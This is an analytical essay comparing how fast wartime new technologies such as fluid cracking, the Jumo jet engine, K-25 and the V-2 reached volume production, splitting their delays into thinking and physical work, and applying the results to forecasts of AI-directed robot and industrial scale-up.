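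Once an authority had ordered production, new technologies did not take much longer than established designs to reach volume production. The medians differ by at most about five months under the alternative decision dates used here, while the times for individual new technologies differ by more than three years. The comparison covers only projects that reached volume production, so it does not show that new technologies were as likely to succeed as established designs.

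The size of the product predicted speed better than its novelty did. Fluid cracking, the bomb-material plants and synthetic rubber needed large new plants and took between 27 and 31 months, counting rubber from January 1942. Ford took 36 months to bring an established bomber design to volume production in a new factory. The magnetron and the fuze needed much less construction and reached volume production within two years of their first orders.

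Every case with a time to volume clearly below 18 months is either a small device or a product for which much of the invention was done before the decision date. Penicillin and the Jumo are in the second group, and both took about four years to go from first demonstration to volume. No large new technology in these cases went from a first working example to sustained volume in less than about 23 months.

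## How much of the delay was thinking and how much was physical work

Engineers developing the new technologies spent part of their time working out what to do and the rest waiting for steel, buildings, test results and official approval. Separating the two gives a rough idea of how much sooner the products could have arrived if people had reasoned faster or better.

### Six kinds of time

A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes longest to complete. The time on that path falls into six kinds.

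| Reason for the wait | Example | How better reasoning could shorten it | Physical floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or diagnosing something | Why the Jumo's blades broke | Directly | None, once the evidence exists |
| A test result | V-2 firings over Poland | Indirectly, through fewer or more informative tests | The length of one test |
| Building plant | The half-mile K-25 building | Indirectly, through simpler designs and better scheduling | Time to dig, pour and assemble |
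| Materials and tools | Refinery compressors | Indirectly, through substitutes | Time to make and deliver them |
| The process's own running time | Mould growing in a tank | Hardly at all, unless someone changes the process | One full cycle |
| A decision | Which barrier to use in K-25 | Directly, but only if the decision was waiting for analysis | None |

Construction is one of the steps whose minimum time is hardest to reduce. The Department of Energy reports that K-25's builders moved almost 3 million cubic yards of earth, because the height of the site varied by as much as 50 feet, and then poured 200,000 cubic yards of concrete. They would have had to do most of this work even if the diffusion barrier had been finished on the first day.

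The cognitive share is the fraction of the critical path that people spent finding, diagnosing or deciding. Waiting for a decision counts only if better analysis would have shortened the wait. Many decisions were late for other reasons. For example, Budrass reports that Albert Speer withheld resources from the Me 262 and its engines to gain influence over aircraft production.

### Estimates for six delays

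The next table applies this method to one delay from each new technology. The ranges are wide because engineers often thought, tested and waited for parts in the same week.

| Delay | Time examined | Thinking and deciding | Cognitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid cracking, rebuilding the pilot plant | 87 days | 3–33 days | 3–38% |
| Jumo 004, blade resonance | 4–9 months | 1–6 months | 25–67% |
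| K-25 barrier, from autumn 1943 | 12–15 months | At least 2–4 months | At least 17% |
| V-2 break-ups | About 24 months | Up to 17 months | Up to about 70% |
| Penicillin, search for a tank-grown strain | Up to 25 months | Unknown | Too few dates |
| Magnetron, change to stamped anodes | 15–26 months | Unknown | Too few dates |

The fluid cracking estimate is the most precise because Reichle dates nearly every step. When Jersey's board approved a full-size unit on 9 May 1940, the pilot plant had run for only 53 days with its unsatisfactory screw pump. A first test of the pump's replacement in late April had gone well. Oil entered the rebuilt pilot plant on 4 August.

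| Dates in 1940 | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9–24 May | 15 | Building a test standpipe |
| 24 May–6 June | 13 | Testing it |
| 6–19 June | 13 | Unclear, probably planning the conversion |
| 19–22 June | 3 | Finishing the new design |
| 22 June–17 July | 25 | Rebuilding the plant |
| 17 July–3 August | 17 | Circulating catalyst and replacing unsuitable valves |
| 3–4 August | 1 | Preparing to add oil |

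Only the three days of design were clearly spent thinking. Adding the unclear period in June and all the time spent on the valves brings the total to 33 days. That is a generous upper limit, because the valve work included taking out the old valves and fitting new ones.

The Jumo's blade failures are the clearest case of a delay that better thinking could have shortened, because the engineers could study the broken blades. The search for the cause took between one and six months, depending on the source. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* dates the failures to the summer of 1943 and Bentele's explanation to December, but elsewhere says he had solved the problem that autumn. Budrass writes that the problem surfaced only late in the year. Making new blades and reaching full production took about three more months.

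The search for a K-25 barrier began much earlier than the period in the table. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, part of the official report by the physicist Henry Smyth, says that by the end of 1941 a single laboratory stage had demonstrated the principle. Most of the next two years went into trying different barriers, and the available dates do not separate the time spent developing ideas from the time spent testing them.

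A dispute then added a delay that is easier to measure. By autumn 1943 Kellex had a better barrier and wanted to strip the unfinished Decatur factory and convert it to make the new design. Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Decatur, IL* reports that Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, opposed this and warned that gaseous diffusion would not produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb without the older barrier. Groves sided with Kellex in January 1944, two to four months after the dispute began. Manufacturers needed roughly ten more months to overcome the main production problems. Part of that time also went to diagnosis, so the table's 17 per cent for thinking is a minimum.

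The V-2 estimate depends on how much sooner the engineers could have understood the problem. For more than a year they fired only over the sea and did not know that missiles were breaking up. They could have questioned their evidence without new equipment, though secrecy and safety were reasons not to fire over land. After the break-ups became obvious in the winter of 1943–44, the engineers still needed to know where to look for the cause. Wikipedia's *List of V-2 test launches* dates the first temperature measurements at the missile's tip to 24 May 1944, about five months later. Counting both periods as thinking gives 17 months. But radio measuring equipment was scarce, and if secrecy and equipment explain most of the wait, thinking could account for very little of the delay.

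The penicillin and magnetron milestones are too far apart for even this kind of estimate. Mould could complete a growing cycle in a tank in three days, so testing about 250 strains would take 25 months with one tank and nine days with 100. Growing time alone need not have made the search slow. A dated list of the moulds that Raper's group tested would help show whether the group was short of samples, staff or ideas.

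Percy Spencer proposed stamping magnetron anodes 15 to 26 months after the British tube reached America. The idea required no new physics, so someone might have thought of it much sooner. But Raytheon may have had little reason to look for a faster method until it had larger orders, and it also needed time to make dies and learn to join the stamped pieces.

### What faster thinking would have saved

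If faster thinking shortens only the cognitive share, the new duration of a project is:

T′ = T × [(1 − c) + c/s]

Suppose a project took 30 months, of which 12 were spent thinking and 18 on physical work. If people thought 100 times faster, the thinking would take about four days and the physical work would still take 18 months, so the whole project would take about 18 months.

Most of that gain comes from the first few multiples of speed. Doubling the speed of thought cuts the project to 24 months, and a tenfold increase cuts it to about 19. Faster thinking can't shorten it below 18 months, because the physical work takes that long. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

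If thinking had been 100 times faster, the fluid cracking pilot plant would have taken between 54 and 84 days instead of 87. The Jumo delay would have fallen to about three months at either end of its range, because making the new blades and starting full production took about that long no matter how quickly someone found the fault.

The formula works only if the steps happen one after another. Suppose engineers need 24 months to solve a problem and builders need 18 months to put up the factory. If both start together, the project takes 24 months and thinking occupies the entire critical path, so c = 1. With s = 100, the formula predicts that the project would take about a week. But it would still take 18 months, because the engineers would finish in about a week and construction would be the critical path.

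Faster thinking saves no time if the physical work going on alongside it takes longer anyway. This is why Hanford's year-long search for a way to seal its fuel delayed the reactor so little, and why diagnosing the Jumo's blade problem instantly might have saved less time than the search for its cause took.

The same limit applies to physical work outside the critical path. Grace, the catalyst maker then called Davison Chemical, received approval for a commercial plant in December 1941 and made its first commercial batch on 9 May 1942. By then, workers at Baton Rouge were loading catalyst into the first fluid cracker, which used a natural clay for its first run. Finishing the catalyst plant a month earlier would probably not have started the refinery any sooner.

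Calculating c from labour hours is therefore a mistake. Hundreds of researchers might work on a project for years without their work determining when it finishes, while one unanswered question about a valve could hold up everyone.

### Could better thinking have replaced the experiments?

The formula also assumes a fixed amount of physical work, but a good engineer can reduce that work by avoiding a bad route, designing a more informative test or choosing a product that is easier to make.

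Suppose a problem takes n rounds of thought and testing, each with a months of thought and p months of physical work. The total is n × (a + p) months. The same 30-month project could consist of ten rounds, each with 1.2 months of thought and 1.8 months of physical work. Thinking 100 times faster would save about 12 months. Halving the number of rounds would save 15, even if nobody thought faster. Doing both would reduce the project to about nine months, half of what the first formula gives.

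Several wartime decisions support this objection. According to the summary in the Nuclear Museum's *Percival Keith's Interview*, the head of Kellex considered the switch from flat barriers to tubes instrumental in finishing K-25. Franz's modest target for the Jumo also reduced the work. Not building the V-2 might have saved the most, since Neufeld argues that its poor return on about two billion marks should have been clear from the outset.

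Thermal diffusion is a less certain example. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, a review in early 1943 favoured expanding the Navy's work on thermal diffusion but not replacing gaseous diffusion with it. Scientists understood gaseous diffusion better in theory, but it turned out to be much slower to build.

Earlier approval of thermal diffusion might have produced some of the enriched uranium sooner. But the plant needed steam from K-25's power station, and crews did not start building that until the end of May 1943. The reviewers probably needed to give more weight to how easy each plant would be to build, and more theoretical work might only have strengthened the case for gaseous diffusion.

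Experts also drew confident conclusions that turned out to be wrong. In 1931 a German army official reported that a liquid-fuel rocket could never lift itself off the ground, because a test engine produced 60 pounds of thrust but needed equipment weighing 400 pounds. According to Dornberger, the report almost ended the work. More careful reasoning could have corrected the mistake, because a larger engine would not necessarily need proportionally heavier equipment. Urey's warning about the K-25 barrier was harder to refute by reasoning alone, since the answer depended on what a factory could make.

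Some calculations also required numbers that only experiments could provide. For example, the pressure in a cracking unit's standpipe is easy to calculate if the density of the powder is known, but that density depends on how much air the moving powder contains. By Reichle's figures, an 88-foot standpipe in the full-size Baton Rouge unit produced about 22 pounds per square inch, and a 113-foot one produced about 31. The greater height alone would have raised the pressure to only about 28. The rest of the increase came from the powder in the taller pipe being denser because it contained less air.

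Jersey could have skipped the separate standpipe test and begun rebuilding the pilot plant at once. If the engineers had also chosen the right valves, they could have saved up to 45 of the 87 days. Doing all the same physical work but thinking instantly could have saved 33. But without the test, they would have been rebuilding their only plant of that size around an idea they had tried once, and a mistake could easily have delayed them by more than 45 days.

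Pilot plants reduced this kind of risk, but they could not reveal every problem that would appear at full scale, as Hanford's xenon shutdown showed. Edwin Gilliland, who worked on fluid cracking, recalled in The Chemical Engineer that the reactors were "much larger than had ever been built for any reaction". At Baton Rouge, operators took 33 days to go from first running oil through the equipment to cracking it in the new unit. A burned-out electrical tube in the dust collector forced a shutdown on 14 May, and a fuel line clogged ten days later. These were small faults, partly because the pilot plant had already exposed the major ones.

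Experience also gave people tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words or drawings. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Lauchlin Currie, who had worked on the K-25 barrier, agreed that Foster Nix's nickel-powder version was good only on a laboratory scale. To produce it in quantity, Frazier Groff and Kenneth Merrill had to learn how the powder behaved in production equipment.

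Expertise could sometimes replace a long series of trials, but even a leading specialist could need a running engine to find a fault. Hans von Ohain said in 1978 that in his early work on jets he had most needed an expert on blade vibration, and that he eventually found one in Bentele, one of Germany's leading specialists. The HeS 011, whose turbine Bentele designed, still suffered blade failures when it ran. *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* traces them to four evenly spaced struts, which excited the blades much as the Jumo's cans and struts had done. Spacing the struts unevenly solved the problem. The account leaves unclear whether these failures came before or after Bentele's work on the Jumo, so he may not yet have had that experience to draw on.

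The V-2 programme comes closest to testing the effect of adding more thinking to a project. In September 1939 the head of the German army ordered the missile to be ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. Dornberger then gave universities, research institutes and companies a list of about a hundred urgent problems, and he recalled that their help brought large advances. But the army first fired the missile in combat in September 1944, three years after the new deadline and about a year after the original one. Neufeld attributes most of the delay to technical difficulties that the planners had underestimated.

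## What the cases imply for AI-directed production of new designs

In AI-directed production, AI systems do the design, planning and management, while people or robots do the manual work. Forecasts of how fast it could grow are usually based on the wartime production of tanks, fighters and bombers, which were established designs. They rarely mention new technologies such as penicillin, the jet engine or the V-2, so they apply best to machines that engineers already know how to build.

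### Car factories, bombers and a billion robots

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Todd estimated that converted car factories could be making a billion humanoid robots a year within five years, though it might take much longer. Todd also guessed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in history.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, replied with a comparison to wartime aircraft. He guessed that human managers could raise robot output from 10,000 to a billion a year in about five years, and that superintelligence could do so in about one.

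The aircraft figures do not support the five-year guess, which requires tenfold growth every year. American combat aircraft output rose about sixfold between 1941 and 1943, or 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, robot output would go from 10,000 to about 940,000 in five years and would take almost 13 years to reach a billion. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* takes a similar, sceptical view, expecting 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

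In an interview that Rodriguez summarises, Kokotajlo argued for converting car plants again. *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, compares the idea with car makers' wartime switch to bombers. But Ford built a new plant for its bombers instead of converting a car factory, and car makers adapted more easily to making aircraft engines than bombers.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?* (May 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a longer sequence with three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally machines build products with atomic precision. Wartime industry most resembles the first phase, when people still do the physical work. Atomically precise manufacturing would be an entirely new technology, and tank production is no guide to how long it would take to invent.

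### Growth before and after a jump in demand

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compare how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 8 months |
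| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases judged most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying that range to today's robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as drones and robotic arms. The figure in the drone row looks low for a product that was first made in small workshops and later reached more than 2 million units a year, so the row may include other drones.

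Synthetic rubber, which had the least familiar manufacturing process in the table, falls outside the range. Its ratio is also hard to use because there was almost no earlier output to compare it with. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the data for fighters, tanks and shells.

A growth rate also leaves out the wait before new factories open. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. Growth rates from the reference cases would then give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Estimating from factories and parts instead, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West, although an American car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months.

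The scarcest part is the reducer, a compact gearbox that trades a motor's speed for turning force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids with six each. A billion such humanoids would need 6 billion, or 2,000 times current annual output. Converting every car factory to build humanoids would achieve little unless reducer production grew as fast as assembly capacity.

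These estimates assume human managers and existing types of robot, so they include neither help from advanced AI nor time for inventing a new machine.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles published in 2026, relies on the structure of present-day industry instead of historical ramps. It starts with the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other, and adds the buildings and machines that each industry uses. It then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that all output goes into further growth. Under those assumptions, the economy doubles in about a year.

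In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains why this is so much faster than growth today. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because nobody would be available to staff extra factories. If robots could staff them, far more output could go into building new factories. Reinvesting even half of output would double the economy every 20 months. Growth would be slower at the start, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

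Binder assumes no new technology and no research, so the calculation applies to copying established designs. At best, it estimates how fast production of a new design might ramp up once the design works.

When the series then lets factories choose among methods that industry uses now or used in the past, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. An economy without human workers needs fewer offices. It can also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every few months. Some old methods become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947 used many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is a worthwhile trade if robots are cheap.

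Even this faster economy has to wait for some physical processes, such as concrete hardening, furnace linings curing, and catalysts being conditioned. The calculation allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure and 30 to 60 days for the cell cultures that produce biological drugs. The penicillin makers faced the same kind of limit, since deep tanks shortened the mould's growing cycle, but only to three days.

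The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which covers energy, introduces new technology. It describes a solar power system designed for quick reproduction, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it, compared with about a year for today's large silicon installations. After accounting for factories and supply-chain delays, the series finds that energy production could double every ten days to a month.

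That figure takes decades of engineering advances into account, but not how quickly AI could make them. The panels depend on perovskite tandem cells, which manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. Energy is also only one limit. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need longer supply chains, and the series acknowledges that their production might grow more slowly. With current methods, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

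### What a repeated invention delay would do to growth

The series includes a simple equation for the cost of waiting:

g = k × e^(−gL)

k is the yearly growth rate if new factories worked as soon as someone paid for them, L is the number of years between payment and operation, and g is the growth rate with that delay. The equation follows from assuming that today's new capacity comes from output set aside L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g.

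When k is 1, g is 1 with no delay, about 0.70 with a half-year delay and 0.43 with a two-year delay. The table gives the corresponding doubling times and those for two economies that are more productive.

| Delay (L) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 4.2 months | 0.8 months |
| Half a year | 11.8 months | 7.3 months | 3.1 months |
| One year | 14.7 months | 9.8 months | 4.8 months |
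| Two years | 19.5 months | 13.8 months | 7.5 months |

Suppose factories take half a year to build, and each new generation then needs another half-year of repairs and redesign before it works, about as long as the Jumo's blade failures lasted. The extra half-year lengthens the doubling time by a quarter when k is 1, from 11.8 to 14.7 months, and by half when k is 10. Invention delays therefore matter more as factories become more productive.

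The delay has this effect only if it recurs. A single half-year delay postpones everything by half a year but leaves the later growth rate unchanged. An economy can also keep copying its old designs while engineers work on new ones. American refiners did this in 1942, when roughly nine tenths of the growth in 100-octane fuel came from proven processes and better use of existing plant. If a new design arrives late, an economy that does this loses only the extra growth the design would have brought.

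Concurrency also avoids the wait, but it produces waste. If an economy with k = 1 skips the half-year of redesign and a third of its new equipment turns out to be useless, k falls to about 0.67 and the economy doubles every 16 months, slightly slower than if it had waited. Starting early gives faster growth in this example only if less than about a quarter of the equipment is useless. Repairs would improve the result, as they did for the B-29s in Kansas, but a single-use product like the V-2 could not be repaired after use.

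This model is much simpler than a real economy, where industries have different delays and only some would change designs at once. It is more useful for comparing delays than for forecasting a date.

### What AI could do that wartime managers could not

Finding and training workers took longer than almost anything else in the established ramps. An AI system that learned to run a production line could be copied to every other plant. Even before capable robots existed, it could help inexperienced people do skilled work. In the interview that Rodriguez summarises, Kokotajlo describes superintelligence using phones to coach unskilled workers through construction tasks.

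Copied expertise would also help with faults like the Jumo's broken blades. If every factory had had a specialist as good as Bentele, the diagnosis might have taken days, though the time saved would still have depended on what else was delaying the project.

Better coordination might save as much time as better engineering. AI managers could track missing parts like those that held up the B-29s in Kansas. They could also revise metal allotments whenever a drawing changed, instead of once a quarter. This would especially help new products, because their parts lists change often.

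AI might also learn more from each unit it builds. Suppose it learned as much from one robot as human engineers would from ten, and costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. Costs would then be about 52 per cent lower than under human engineers at the same output (1 − 10^(−0.32)). This would be a one-time gain, equal to a little over three doublings. Costs would still fall by 20 per cent per doubling after that, unless AI also made the learning curve steeper.

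Todd expects a faster expansion partly because robots could work on construction sites day and night. A speed-up of two to ten times would cut Willow Run's 36 months to between 4 and 18 months. The slower half of that range seems reasonable for a familiar product. Four months would be less than the 8 months Tesla's Shanghai factory took from groundbreaking to trial production, which is one of the fastest modern examples Denain and Rivière cite. S-50's builders had their first racks ready even sooner, but they were copying a Navy design.

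The incentive to build could also be larger than in wartime. Denain and Rivière point out that robots replacing much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in Epoch's table. Manufacturers could therefore spend heavily to remove each shortage.

### Advantages that a new design might lack

The fastest wartime ramps drew on existing skills, such as Bell's in making vacuum tubes and Pfizer's in fermentation. Japan had a good magnetron but lacked the industry to make it in quantity. A robot with a truly new design could face the same problem if it needed a part that few companies made. AI could design a substitute, but the substitute might also need a new supply chain.

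Parts for robots with very dexterous hands are an example. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and that such hands could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. Simpler robots would avoid much of this problem. Companies have already done precise work with plain grippers by improving the software, and Binder argues that future machines could carry tools directly on their arms instead of holding them. Franz made a similar choice when he settled for a modest Jumo design.

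Wartime customers also accepted products that few private buyers would want. The Luftwaffe could use an engine that needed an overhaul after 25 hours because it expected to lose the aircraft soon. Binder's example robot costs $30,000 and replaces work worth $30 an hour, so it must run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks nonstop, to repay its price. If it failed permanently after 25 hours, it would have done $750 worth of work.

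A short working life is acceptable if it is predictable and comfortably longer than the payback time. The one-year solar panels are meant to meet both conditions. Early versions of a new machine often don't, because nobody yet knows which parts will fail. If many robots spent their time waiting for repairs, a forecast of the number built could be as misleading as the early production count for the B-29.

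Governments also gave wartime factories metal, machine tools and workers that other producers wanted. A private robot boom would have to bid for these resources. Binder expects investors to push up the prices of machinery and construction at first, and suggests more people might work in factories during the boom. Competing robot companies could also duplicate orders and hoard scarce parts, much as the American armed services did before the Controlled Materials Plan. A government could impose a similar plan, but Congress and the president imposed the original only because the country was at war.

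### How far AI already reduces physical testing

To shorten invention delays by more than the time people spend thinking, AI must also reduce the number of things engineers have to build and test. In protein design, for example, specialised models can supply sequences and choose candidates, but a laboratory still has to make the proteins and test whether they bind to their targets. If one design in nine succeeded, the laboratory would have to make and test an average of nine designs for each success.

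At that rate, a laboratory would need to test about 26 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds, if each succeeds or fails independently. It could make and test all 26 at once, so the search might need only one round of small physical tests, which would be a short delay. A useful drug would need many more tests, since a protein can bind to its target and still be harmful or ineffective.

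Automated laboratories instead run the tests faster. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, heat and X-ray powders while software chooses the next recipe. In 2023 its builders reported making dozens of inorganic compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists disputed whether the software had identified the products correctly and whether any of them were new. The robots saved time between experiments, but the powders still needed hours in a furnace, and people still had to check the products.

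Both examples resemble the search for a better penicillin mould more than the construction of K-25, because proteins, powders and moulds are small enough to test in large numbers. Nobody could afford to build 26 versions of a refinery or a reactor, so engineers would have to test the parts separately and simulate the rest. Simulation would probably have helped with the Jumo's blades, which failed because of a well-understood kind of vibration. It would have been less reliable for Hanford's xenon problem, because no earlier reactor had run at high enough power to provide the data.
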